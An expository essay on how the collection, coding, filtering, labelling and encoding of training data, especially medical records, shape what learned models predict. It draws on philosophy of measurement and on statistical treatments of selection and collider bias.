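# How the choice of training data shapes what a learned system treats as real

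## How the world becomes a training set

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples. To make a program that spots sick patients, a developer gathers past cases, called the training data, instead of writing rules. The developer then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program, called its parameters, until the program predicts those cases well. The result is a model. Chatbots are built on language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Similar methods produce models that predict the next entry in a medical record or tomorrow's weather.

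A model of illness learns from records, not from direct contact with ill people. People made those records, usually for another purpose, such as treating a patient or billing an insurer, and other people later sorted and converted them. What the model learns depends on how people made and processed the records as well as on the illness.

### From a sick patient to a training example

Suppose a man arrives in hospital with sepsis (called septicaemia in some diagnosis lists), a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. His condition is a *latent state*, which causes the readings and notes in his file but is never itself recorded. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) trace the route from care to research file and identify 13 places where bias can enter. They write about general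 practice, but most of the steps are the same in a hospital.

Before anything enters a dataset, somebody must decide to measure it. Verheij and colleagues note that British payment rules promoted blood-pressure readings for everyone, while Dutch rules promoted them only for patients with certain chronic diseases, so a missing reading means different things in the two countries. In hospitals, the decision to test is itself informative. Laboratories collect routine samples early in the morning, so a sample taken at another hour often means a doctor was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a test is ordered sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

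Someone then has to diagnose the illness and enter a code for it. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) had physicians reread the charts of 10,334 cases from ten German hospitals. Only 34.4% of the patients with severe sepsis had the matching code in the hospital's billing data. For sepsis in general, the share with a code ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% across hospitals. Milder conditions also go uncoded. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* found that 39.8% of patients whose readings met the threshold for high blood pressure had no coded diagnosis of it.

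Epic, a company that makes record-keeping software for hospitals, runs a pool of de-identified records called Cosmos, which covers over 300 million patients from 310 health systems. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models named Comet on it. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, they warn that care at hospitals outside the pool leaves gaps in the data. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), who built Comet's successor, point out in *Curiosity-0826-4B* that if a patient goes home and dies, Cosmos may have no record of the death unless someone reports it later. After a patient's last entry, their model adds markers for elapsed time. These markers mean only that nobody observed anything, so a dead patient can look the same as a healthy one.

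Developers then filter the records. Waxler and colleagues kept adults who had at least two successive face-to-face visits within two years. This rule and some further cleaning left 118 million patients. The rule sensibly removes people who get most of their care elsewhere, but it probably also skews the sample towards sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those in a high-risk class had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. Any requirement for plentiful data therefore favours the sick, though requiring two visits is milder than requiring many blood tests.

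If a model is meant to predict one particular thing, somebody must also choose the label, the value that counts as the right answer. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that Epic defined sepsis by treatment and care for the alarm it sells, the Epic Sepsis Model, whereas outside evaluators used criteria from the CDC and Medicare. Epic's kind of label marks when doctors acted, which differs from the time marked by clinical criteria. In a survey of 153 clinicians, *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* found that they would start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use. Comet and Curiosity need no separate label because the next entry in the record serves as the answer, so any choices made in the coding step carry over to them.

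The last step is encoding, which converts the record into tokens, the units that the model processes. Comet's encoding sorts the values of each laboratory test into ten bins that hold equal numbers of values, so a mildly raised value can land in the same bin as a critical one. Curiosity uses 30 bins, with finer divisions at the extremes. Its errors in predicting laboratory values were 18 to 46% lower than its predecessor's, but it is also a larger model with a different training recipe, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the bins. Encoding also involves choices about timing. Cosmos stores the date of a diagnosis but not the time, and Comet's encoding puts the diagnosis at the start of the hospital visit if both fall on the same day. If doctors diagnose a man with sepsis on the evening of the day he arrives, the diagnosis therefore appears in the data before the blood tests that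 led to it.

The *observation process* includes every step from the decision to measure to the final tokens. It produces a *training distribution*, the probabilities with which different records appear in the training data. The developer usually cares instead about the *target population*, which is all the cases for which the system's answers ought to hold, whether or not anyone recorded them. The *selection variable* S links the two. It equals 1 when a case enters the training set and 0 when it doesn't. S is 0 for a patient who never went to hospital, and also for one whose record the filter removed.

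### What training rewards

Training means reducing prediction error. Given an input x (the patient's record so far, say), the model assigns a probability q(y | x) to each possible y that could come next. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −log q(y | x), where y is the actual outcome. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

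The training data contain only cases with S = 1. For a given x, the average penalty over such cases is therefore

−Σ p(y | x, S=1) log q(y | x), summed over all outcomes y.

This sum splits into two parts:

H(p) + D(p ‖ q), where p stands for p(y | x, S=1).

H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the recorded outcomes are, and no choice of q changes it. D, the relative entropy, measures how far q lies from p. It is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same. So the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is

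q(y | x) = p(y | x, S=1).

The derivation does not use p(y | x), the distribution in the world. This distribution matches p(y | x, S=1), the distribution in the training set, if, among cases with the same x, the chance of entering the training set does not depend on y. Otherwise the two can differ, and collecting more data in the same way only brings the model closer to p(y | x, S=1).

The German sepsis study gives a sense of the size of the gap. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital (y) for patients with severe sepsis (x), and its training set contains only cases coded as severe sepsis. Among coded cases, 41.9% died, compared with 27.8% of all the cases that physicians found in the charts. A model that answered 27.8% would be nearer the truth about severe sepsis but would do worse in training, with an average log loss of 0.73 on the coded cases, against 0.68 for a model that answered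 41.9%. The comparison is a little rough because about one coded case in six did not meet the criteria when physicians reviewed the charts, which mixes false labels with selection, and because the sample of ten hospitals leaves wide margins of error. But Schwarzkopf and colleagues found a gap in the same direction under every definition of sepsis they tried. The likely reason is that hospitals code the most serious cases more reliably, and they did code patients in intensive care more accurately than others.

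The same mathematics applies to language models. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) defines a good language model as one with a small relative entropy between its own distribution over texts and the language's true distribution. Nobody knows the true distribution, so developers measure the model against a very large sample of text and assume that the sample comes from it. Every part of the observation process affects whether that assumption holds.

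### Three meanings of "treats as real"

The phrase "a model treats something as real" can refer to three separate things, and people often switch between them when arguing about training data. The phrase need not imply that the model has beliefs.

One is the *rewarded distribution*, the p(y | x, S=1) of the derivation above. A clear case is Delphi-2M, a model presented by Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on the diagnoses of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study that did not have hospital records for every participant and period. Hospitals make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital entry as for people who have none. Some of this difference arises because people with hospital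 histories tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it is also an artefact of which records the Biobank had, although the prediction is correct for those records.

Another is the *represented state*, meaning the quantities inside the model that stand for conditions in the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) picture a good predictor as containing hidden states for aspects of the world, together with a model of how data collection, which they liken to a camera, turns those states into text. This is a proposal about what such models might be like and doesn't prove that any given model is built this way. In Delphi-2M, the internal codes for diseases cluster by medical category, although the model wasn't given those categories. Some of the clustering follows the source of the records instead, so the model seems to represent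 a mixture of diseases and record-keeping.

We can't tell from a good score whether a model tracks an illness or doctors' suspicion of it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay and 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it scored 0.47. Less information is available early in a stay, which may explain some of the fall. Still, a score no better than chance suggests that the model mostly picked up the doctors' suspicion from the record and added little information about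 the illness.

The remaining meaning is the *assumed situation*, the circumstances in which the model's output would be the right response. The date is the simplest example. Hubinger and colleagues observe that for a language model the time of data collection is another hidden variable to estimate, and that a model trained only on past text may not generalize to later times. If such a model is asked, two years after its data end, who holds some office, it may name the last holder in its data. Its internal record of who followed whom can be correct up to that point, but it answers as if no time had passed. Whether a task is a test or real work is also a hidden circumstance, and so is survival in Delphi-2M's data. Volunteers had to be alive to join the Biobank, and most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the mortality that the model learned leaves out deaths before recruitment.

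An invented case shows how the rewarded distribution, the represented state and the assumed situation can differ. A woman has a high fever at home, and her doctor runs her file, which has no hospital entries, through a model of Delphi's type. People with such files seldom received a septicaemia code in the training data, so the rewarded distribution gives the code a low probability, and so does the model. Some quantity inside the model may still track the severity of her infection quite well, because severity helps to predict other entries, such as kidney failure or death. The low probability is right for her only if the lack of hospital entries means what it usually meant in the training data. If her file has none only because her doctor's computer isn't linked to the hospital, the assumed situation is wrong, but the rewarded distribution and the represented state are unchanged.

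### What the data leave open

*Learning to See* (Akten, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2020) describes an artwork in which networks of identical design turn live video into new pictures. A network trained only on images of the sea turns whatever is in front of the camera into waves. Others, trained on images of flowers or on photographs from the Hubble telescope, produce petals or galaxies. The artists chose their method to make the effect striking, so the work illustrates the power of training data but does not measure it. Data are not all that matters, though the work could give that impression.

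The log-loss result holds in an ideal case, with unlimited data, a model flexible enough to express any distribution, and a procedure that finds the best one. Even then, it determines only the model's outputs, and only for inputs that occur in the training set. If every septicaemia patient in a training set has both a certain blood result and a hospital entry, and no other patient has either, a model that relies on the blood result will have the same loss as one that relies on the entry. Their predictions will differ at a clinic where some patients have one without the other. Which model training produces depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given design and training procedure to arrive at one well-fitting solution rather than another.

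How far a model's fit to its training data constrains its internal workings is a matter of judgement. Resnik grants that a language model could match human text without containing the process by which people produce it, but he would find it shocking if models this good had not captured important parts of that process. Hubinger and colleagues consider a wider range of things a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, and an agent pursuing its own aims. They favour the predictive model as a working assumption, but they have to argue for it on grounds such as simplicity because performance alone does not show which possibility is correct.

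Capacity also matters, because a model with few parameters cannot store every regularity in its data, and training tends to keep those that reduce the loss most. Waxler and colleagues trained Comet models with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters on records from the same archive. The larger models produced fewer impossible diagnosis and drug codes and generally forecast better, though they also trained for longer. But Shmatko and colleagues found that about 2 million parameters worked best for the Biobank's 400,000 people.

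The development of Curiosity shows that even a small design choice can matter. Nagarathnam and colleagues wanted the model to handle patient histories of up to 16,384 tokens, twice the original limit, so they had to choose how it would encode each token's position. A technique that had worked in smaller models caused the large one to leave out the tokens that mark the end of a hospital visit when histories grew long, and its predictions of length of stay got worse. The developers went back to the original position encoding, which preserved the ends of visits better even though the patient records were the same.

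## Measurement, data and ground truth

Scientists depended on records long before machine learning, because their theories rest on what their instruments detect. Philosophers of science have studied the consequences of this dependence.

### Eddington's net

In the best-known illustration, from *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the physicist Eddington (1939) imagined a scientist who studies fish hauling up a net and concluding from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which the net is not fit to catch. The scientist answers that anything the net can't catch is outside the subject.

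Anyone who measured the mesh could have predicted the minimum length without going to sea. In his 1940 review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the philosopher C. D. Broad noted that the generalization should be about fish "that I can catch". That version has no exceptions, but it leaves open whether small fish exist. The mesh doesn't explain why everything in the catch had gills, however. A large jellyfish would have stayed in the net, so the absence of jellyfish from the catch is at least some evidence about the sea.

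Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, uses a pond version of the story to work out what we can learn from a catch. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Suppose the fish in a pond are either 90% large or 10% large. A net that takes fish at random catches a large one with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so a single large fish favours "mostly large" by nine to one. Now suppose that small fish slip through the mesh and every cast is certain to catch something. The probability of catching a large fish is then 1 under both hypotheses, so the catch favours neither, however many large fish are caught.

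A larger catch tells us more about what is in a pond if the net samples at random. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives the example of a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If 5% of the fish in the pond were shorter than that, the probability that a random net would catch none of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if the net's mesh is too wide to hold the short fish, we would expect the same catch however many of them there are.

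Kotzen's assumption that every cast catches something matters, because without it a full net can be informative. Suppose each cast meets one fish, and the net comes up empty if the fish is small. The net will then come up full nine times in ten if the pond holds mostly large fish, and once in ten if it doesn't. Kotzen discusses a similar case in which a prisoner survives a firing squad. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that the shooters meant to miss, because he was much more likely to survive if they did. The fisherman has to count the empty casts to use this sort of evidence properly. Training sets seldom include the equivalent of empty casts, because cases with S = 0 usually go unrecorded.

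Kotzen points out that we can't take everything about the observation process into account. That the process brought up a large fish is also a fact about the process, and if we took it as given, the catch would have probability 1 under every hypothesis and nothing would ever be evidence for anything. It is hard to say in general which facts to include, which is one of Kotzen's reasons for wanting a different rule. In simple cases like the pond, the useful information is how the net works, and for a dataset it is presumably how the data were collected.

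Eddington had some sympathy with the ichthyologist. He thought that physicists should keep to what they can observe, but that they should also examine their net, by which he meant human senses and habits of thought. He claimed that physicists could derive all the fundamental laws of physics, and even the constants in them, by examining this net. Broad reported that his expert colleagues would not accept this, though he was convinced that none of them had studied the arguments. Broad also objected on logical grounds that no argument from purely general premises can yield a particular number.

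The fishing story doesn't depend on that larger claim, but the ichthyologist's reply overlooks that a finer net may catch fish this one can't. Rereading charts, as physicians did in the German sepsis study, can catch cases that billing codes miss. A lot of training data could be checked with a similarly finer measurement, although doing so may cost too much to be practical.

### From readings to phenomena

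Even after collecting data, scientists rarely compare it directly with a theory. Patrick Suppes's *Models of Data* (1962) describes several layers between the two. His example is a learning experiment in which a subject chooses one of two responses on each trial and the experimenter then reinforces one of them. The theory includes an unobservable learning rate and covers infinite sequences of trials, but the experiment yields only a finite list of responses and reinforcements.

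Suppes called a cleaned-up, structured version of such a list a model of the data, where "model" does not mean a trained program. Before using it, researchers run statistical checks, for instance on whether the rate of reinforcement stayed constant from trial to trial. The next layer down is the design of the experiment, such as how the experimenter randomized left and right. Conditions like noise and lighting form the bottom layer, and no one includes them in the theory. Scientists test the theory against the model of the data, and if all went well, they no longer need to consider the lower layers. The tokens in a medical training set are a model of data in much the same sense. A program trained on them has access to the lower layers only through the traces those layers leave in the tokens.

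In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward drew a related distinction between data and phenomena. Data are the records that a particular procedure produces in a particular place, such as one laboratory's thermometer readings from samples of melting lead. Phenomena are stable features of the world that many different procedures can detect, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C. The readings scatter because samples contain impurities, instruments vary and people make mistakes. A theory of metals explains the melting point, but not why a thermometer showed 327.1 °C on a certain afternoon. Researchers infer the phenomenon from the data by averaging readings and ruling out faults.

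Training by log loss involves no such distinction. A model that predicts the readings can lower its loss by learning the melting point. If something in the input reveals which laboratory took a reading, the model can lower its loss further by learning that the laboratory's thermometer reads half a degree high, an error a physicist would try to remove. Delphi-2M tends to group some diseases by the source of their records, which looks like an effect of this kind.

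In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2024) argues that machine learning conflicts with Bogen and Woodward's claim that data serve as evidence only within a particular experimental setting, because machine-learning researchers often reuse data that other people gathered for other purposes. Andrews is right that data are used more widely than this claim allows, and Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena seems to matter more when they are, because the people who train the model are then unlikely to know about faults in the original measurements, such as a faulty thermometer.

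### Checking the first thermometers

To correct a thermometer that reads high, you need a better thermometer, which the first people to build thermometers didn't have. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of the instrument centred on this problem. A thermometer shows the volume V of some fluid, and its user needs a rule T = f(V) to convert that volume to a temperature T. The obvious way to find f is to record V at a range of known temperatures, but knowing those temperatures requires a thermometer that already works.

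Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds the same problem in measures of quality of life, which, like measures of heat, have to link something observable to something whose value is unknown. Eddington encountered it with length. A standard of length must not depend on a measurement of length, so he proposed to define it by the lattice of a crystal, specified in the terms of quantum theory. But physicists define the quantities of quantum theory by what they can do with ordinary instruments, so the definition still depends on lengths. According to Broad, Eddington considered this circularity harmless.

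By the eighteenth century, makers could mark mercury, alcohol and air thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the three types gave different readings between those points. Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights at 0° and 100° ought to give 50°, and the mercury thermometer came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, and he could not check this without a trustworthy thermometer.

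In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that avoided the assumption. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same bath. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test, disagreeing by several degrees at around 300 °C. Air thermometers agreed closely with one another even when Regnault filled them to different densities, and he chose air as his standard.

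Regnault avoided the circularity by checking whether thermometer readings agreed with one another, which didn't require knowing any true temperature. The process also started from a rough guide, the bodily sense of hot and cold. People came to trust early instruments, which mostly matched that sense, and then used them to correct it. Chang calls this step-by-step improvement epistemic iteration.

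Regnault's test can show that at least one of two thermometers is wrong, but it can't show that either is right, because thermometers that agree may share an error. Later in the century, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature without reference to any particular fluid, and physicists could then estimate how far air thermometers departed from that definition. People who label data can also share errors. Two radiologists who agree about a scan have passed a version of Regnault's test, but both may have learned the same mistaken rule. Like any sensor, an instrument that agrees with others today may also stop tracking the quantity it measures when conditions change.

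### When the label is a stand-in

Psychologists have a harder version of Regnault's problem. He could compare thermometers by putting them in the same bath, but psychologists have no equivalent way to compare two people's depression. They usually call their goal *construct validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures the quantity it is said to capture. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases where there is no accepted standard to check a test against. Researchers instead check whether the scores vary as they would if the test measured the intended quantity. For example, scores on a depression scale should rise and fall with other measures of depression, and should not mainly follow something else, such as physical tiredness.

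In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many machine learning systems try to measure quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. They argued that much of the harm from these systems comes from a mismatch between the quantity and the proxy used to measure it.

A mismatch of this kind differs from the fault in Eddington's net. Let z be the quantity the developer cares about and y the recorded label. As the previous section showed, the best predictor in training is p(y | x, S=1). If the net were perfect and every case in the target population entered the training set, the best predictor would be p(y | x), which still describes y, not z. A more representative sample therefore won't repair a bad label. Ordinary testing won't expose it either, because developers normally score a model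 on the same kind of label they trained it on.

The best-documented example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra care, such as more help from nurses and easier appointments. The algorithm's label was the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. Cost is an appealing label because insurers record it for everyone and sick people tend to cost more.

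The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm did not take race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers then compared how many chronic illnesses Black and White patients with the same score had. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

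The explanation was that care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that poverty makes care harder to reach, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less.

An accurate forecast of cost can have this effect. Suppose that spending on a patient with n illnesses is a × n dollars, and that the programme admits everyone whose forecast exceeds c dollars. If the forecasts are perfect, a patient needs more than c/a illnesses to qualify. If a is 20% lower for one group, its members need 25% more illnesses to qualify.

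A count of illnesses is also a stand-in for health, because a patient who seldom sees a doctor receives few diagnoses, just as he runs up few bills. The researchers partly addressed this problem by also looking at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had worse values on several of these measures too, including blood sugar among people with diabetes. The gap therefore appeared in measures that depend on different parts of the observation process. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, the count of illnesses would have understated the gap.

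To test how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data with the same inputs but different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the team, the manufacturer reproduced the bias in a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. Combining a prediction of health with the prediction of cost reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%. The trial did not establish which version hospitals went on to use.

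Press reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019 two New York State regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule that bars health organizations receiving federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. These organizations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and certain other traits as inputs. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no race input, so such a search could easily have missed it, though the ban on discrimination would still apply.

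### Can a model be free of theory?

Whoever chose cost as the label made an assumption about how spending relates to health. People disagree about whether machine learning always depends on such assumptions about its subject. In 2008 the magazine *Wired* declared the "end of theory", arguing that enough data would make scientific models unnecessary. Most philosophers of science have disagreed, and Andrews is among the firmest.

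Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to mean any domain knowledge or prior conception of the subject. In this sense, every measurement involves theory, because the investigator must assume there is something to measure, choose what to leave out, and decide how finely and how often to measure. Physicists, for example, cool their detectors because they already know that heat adds noise. Andrews adds that the numbers in a dataset refer to nothing until people interpret them, and that a trained model's parameters get their meaning from the data.

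Andrews also argues that no method of generalizing from examples works for every problem, so every method needs some inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics prove a version of the premise under conditions that Andrews admits are very artificial. The conclusion seems correct, but the bias need not come from knowledge of the subject. For example, a network that processes images can be designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is useful for both cat photographs and brain scans.

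In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini accept that scientists need theory to use a machine-learning model, but deny that anyone needs it to build one. They call a step "theory-indifferent" if it can be done without domain knowledge. They contrast machine learning with the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and removed people. Nobody could write down its equations without some idea of how infections spread. But an engineer with a network that finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could adjust a few settings and retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without knowing anything about knees.

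Termine and colleagues claim only that developers can do without expert knowledge of the subject, not that they always do. As both papers point out, the developers of AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, drew heavily on biology. They designed parts of the network and its training penalties around the geometry of proteins. But Termine and colleagues have a good case that such knowledge is optional. Earlier systems for diagnosing psychiatric disorders relied on features that experts picked out, such as the thickness of the cortex, whereas later ones learn their own features from the pixels.

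Andrews also maintains that trying to avoid theory makes for bad science, and contrasts AlphaFold's success with a failure in the study of gene activity in single cells. Biologists often reduce high-dimensional measurements to a two-dimensional plot and then look for clusters. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter found that the standard procedure badly distorts the data. A plot that forced the same data into the outline of an elephant preserved the important features about as well as the standard plots, or better. But Andrews's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of theory, because AlphaFold's developers could check their predictions against experimentally determined structures, while there is no agreed right answer for how a two-dimensional plot of cells should look.

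The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because Termine and colleagues accept that theory gets into the data. Curators of a biological database sort its entries by biological concepts, and any model trained on the entries inherits those concepts. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-infection", but they say it doesn't count as theory in model-building, because data specialists prepare the datasets separately and many different models use the same ones.

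That is a reasonable division of labour, but it settles little about what a model learns. The person who trains the model may not need a theory because someone else has already applied one. Termine and colleagues also define good performance as accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training sample. In Eddington's terms, you can learn to predict the catch without a theory of the sea, but you need one to say what the catch implies about the sea. Termine and colleagues call the infection "asymptomatic" because it plays no part in how people build the model, but the cost label had visible effects once hospitals used the scores.

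### Constructed and objective

Machine-learning researchers train and score models against reference values that they call the *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. People decide what to measure, whose judgement to accept and which categories to use, and different decisions would have produced a different ground truth. *Position* concludes that the process is "creative, interpretative, contingent, and therefore subjective".

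Training data, including physical measurements, often reflects how it was produced as well as what it describes. One team catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars, counting a crater only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. Some new craters must have failed this test because no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact. A widely used dataset of mushrooms has two labels, edible and poisonous. Its makers labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were. The weather records used to train many forecasting models are partly the output of an older kind of forecasting model.

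The step from "constructed" to "subjective" is weaker. In the more useful sense of the word, a measurement is objective if, once people have settled what to measure and how, the result depends on the world and not on who does the measuring. Requiring freedom from all human choices would rule out every ground truth, but also every thermometer reading. Many constructed ground truths are at least roughly objective in the useful sense. For example, once people have defined a fresh crater and selected the images, they can't choose whether the crater is missing from the earlier one. Regnault's standard thermometer took years of deliberate construction, which made its readings more objective.

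Another of their Mars examples shows that different ground truths need not conflict. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. After they regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a new model was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues reasonably say that neither ground truth is the right one until we know the purpose, but a coarse map and a fine one can both be correct. Much of the gain may come from the regrouping itself, because confusing two similar terrains no longer counts as a mistake when they fall in the same class.

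Some of the paper's best criticisms make sense only if a ground truth can be factually wrong. Högberg and colleagues ask whether the treatment of the unknown mushrooms introduced errors, and a label can be wrong only if the mushroom is in fact safe or unsafe to eat. They also cite a study in which undocumented processing had made a public MRI dataset artificially easy, so performance fell by 47% on newly collected data. It would be hard to say what had gone wrong there if ground truths were merely subjective.

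Some labels are subjective because the answer changes with the annotator, not simply because people constructed them. Whether a sentence sounds positive or hostile can depend on the reader's culture and mood, and careful annotators may disagree even after reading the same instructions. The usual practice of taking a majority vote then produces a single answer where there may not be one. Expert labels often fall between the subjective and the objective. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, even though the patient either has a tumour or doesn't.

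Researchers can test for each of these two kinds of dependence. They can keep the definitions fixed and change the annotators, which shows how far a label depends on who applies it. They can also keep the annotators and change the definitions or the sources. Högberg and colleagues recommend something like this second test when they ask developers to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results. They cite work by Benjamin Recht and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used as a standard test for image recognition. Recht's team gathered new test images from the same source and found that changing how they sampled the images could greatly shift models' measured accuracy.

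## Selection bias in training sets

Selection bias occurs when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter a dataset. The dataset can then misrepresent the world even if every label is correct. Training pushes a model towards p(y | x, S=1), the distribution of labels y given inputs x among recorded cases (S=1), so the harm depends on how much that differs from p(y | x), the distribution among all cases.

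### When selection matters

For a yes-or-no outcome, Bayes' rule links the two distributions. The link is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that y is 1 divided by the probability that it is 0. For cases with a given x,

odds in the data = odds in the world × P(S=1 | x, y=1) / P(S=1 | x, y=0).

The last fraction is the chance that a positive case gets recorded divided by the chance that a negative one does. Suppose 10% of people with certain symptoms have a disease, so the true odds are 1 to 9. If people with the disease are three times as likely to enter the dataset as people without it, the odds in the data are 3 to 9, and a model trained on that data will learn a risk of 25%. If both groups are equally likely to enter, the fraction is 1 and the model will learn the correct risk of 10%.

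Selection that depends only on the model's inputs, x, does no harm if data are unlimited and two other conditions hold. First, every x in the target population must have some chance of being selected, because otherwise the data contain no information about it. Second, the model must be flexible enough to fit one part of the range without spoiling its fit elsewhere. For example, if a clinic records 90% of its older patients and 5% of its younger ones, a model that takes age as an input can still learn the right risk at every age under these conditions. But a straight line fitted to a curved relationship can't be right everywhere. Training makes it most accurate where most of the data lie, so its estimates would be less accurate for the clinic's younger patients.

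Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on NN Generalization*, examine what happens when a training set leaves out some kind of example. They imagine a network that sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt. They remove every training image with a certain attribute, such as one colour, assume that the network works just as well as before, and ask how it could do so. They conclude that a network may be unable to recover colours, or bricks tilted out of the image plane, if its training set has too few examples of them. They did not train a network, so their argument doesn't show how often real ones fail. The effect of missing examples also depends on how the bricks are to be sorted, since a network that has never seen a red brick might still sort red bricks by shape.

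Selection does more damage when it depends on the outcome. Suppose conditions A and B are independent, each affects 10% of a population, and a hospital admits exactly the people who have at least one.

| Group | People per 100 | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 1 | Yes |
| A only | 9 | Yes |
| B only | 9 | Yes |
| Neither | 81 | No |

The hospital admits 19 of every 100 people. Of the 10 admitted patients with A, one (10%) also has B. The other 9 were admitted because they have B, so every patient without A in the hospital's records has B. In the population, B affects 10% of people whether or not they have A.

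A model trained to predict B from A on these admissions will learn to predict a 10% chance of B for patients with A and a 100% chance for patients without it. Both figures are correct for admitted patients, on whom the model's average log loss is 0.17, compared with 1.26 for a model that gives everyone the population's figure of 10%. But if a doctor in the town uses the model on a healthy person, it will predict B with certainty. Its predictions for townspeople with A are still accurate, because the hospital admits all of them, with or without B.

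Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this effect in 1946, and it is often named after him. The more general term is *collider bias*, so called because the arrows from two causes (A and B) meet at a common effect (admission) in a causal diagram. Looking only at cases where the effect occurred creates an association between the causes even if there is none in the world.

### Why a bigger sample doesn't fix it

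It is tempting to think that enough data will wash out a small bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula that shows why it won't. Take a population of N people and some quantity G, such as whether a person plans to vote for a certain candidate. A dataset covers n of these people, a share f = n/N. The error of its average is exactly

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

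Here σ is the standard deviation of G in the population, and the middle term depends only on coverage. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation between G and the selection variable S across the whole population.

The derivation starts from the sample average, which is the population average of S × G divided by f, the population average of S. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of S and G, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation of S and G times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S, a yes-or-no variable with average f, is √(f(1−f)). Dividing by f gives the formula, which holds however people got into the sample, as long as the recorded values are correct.

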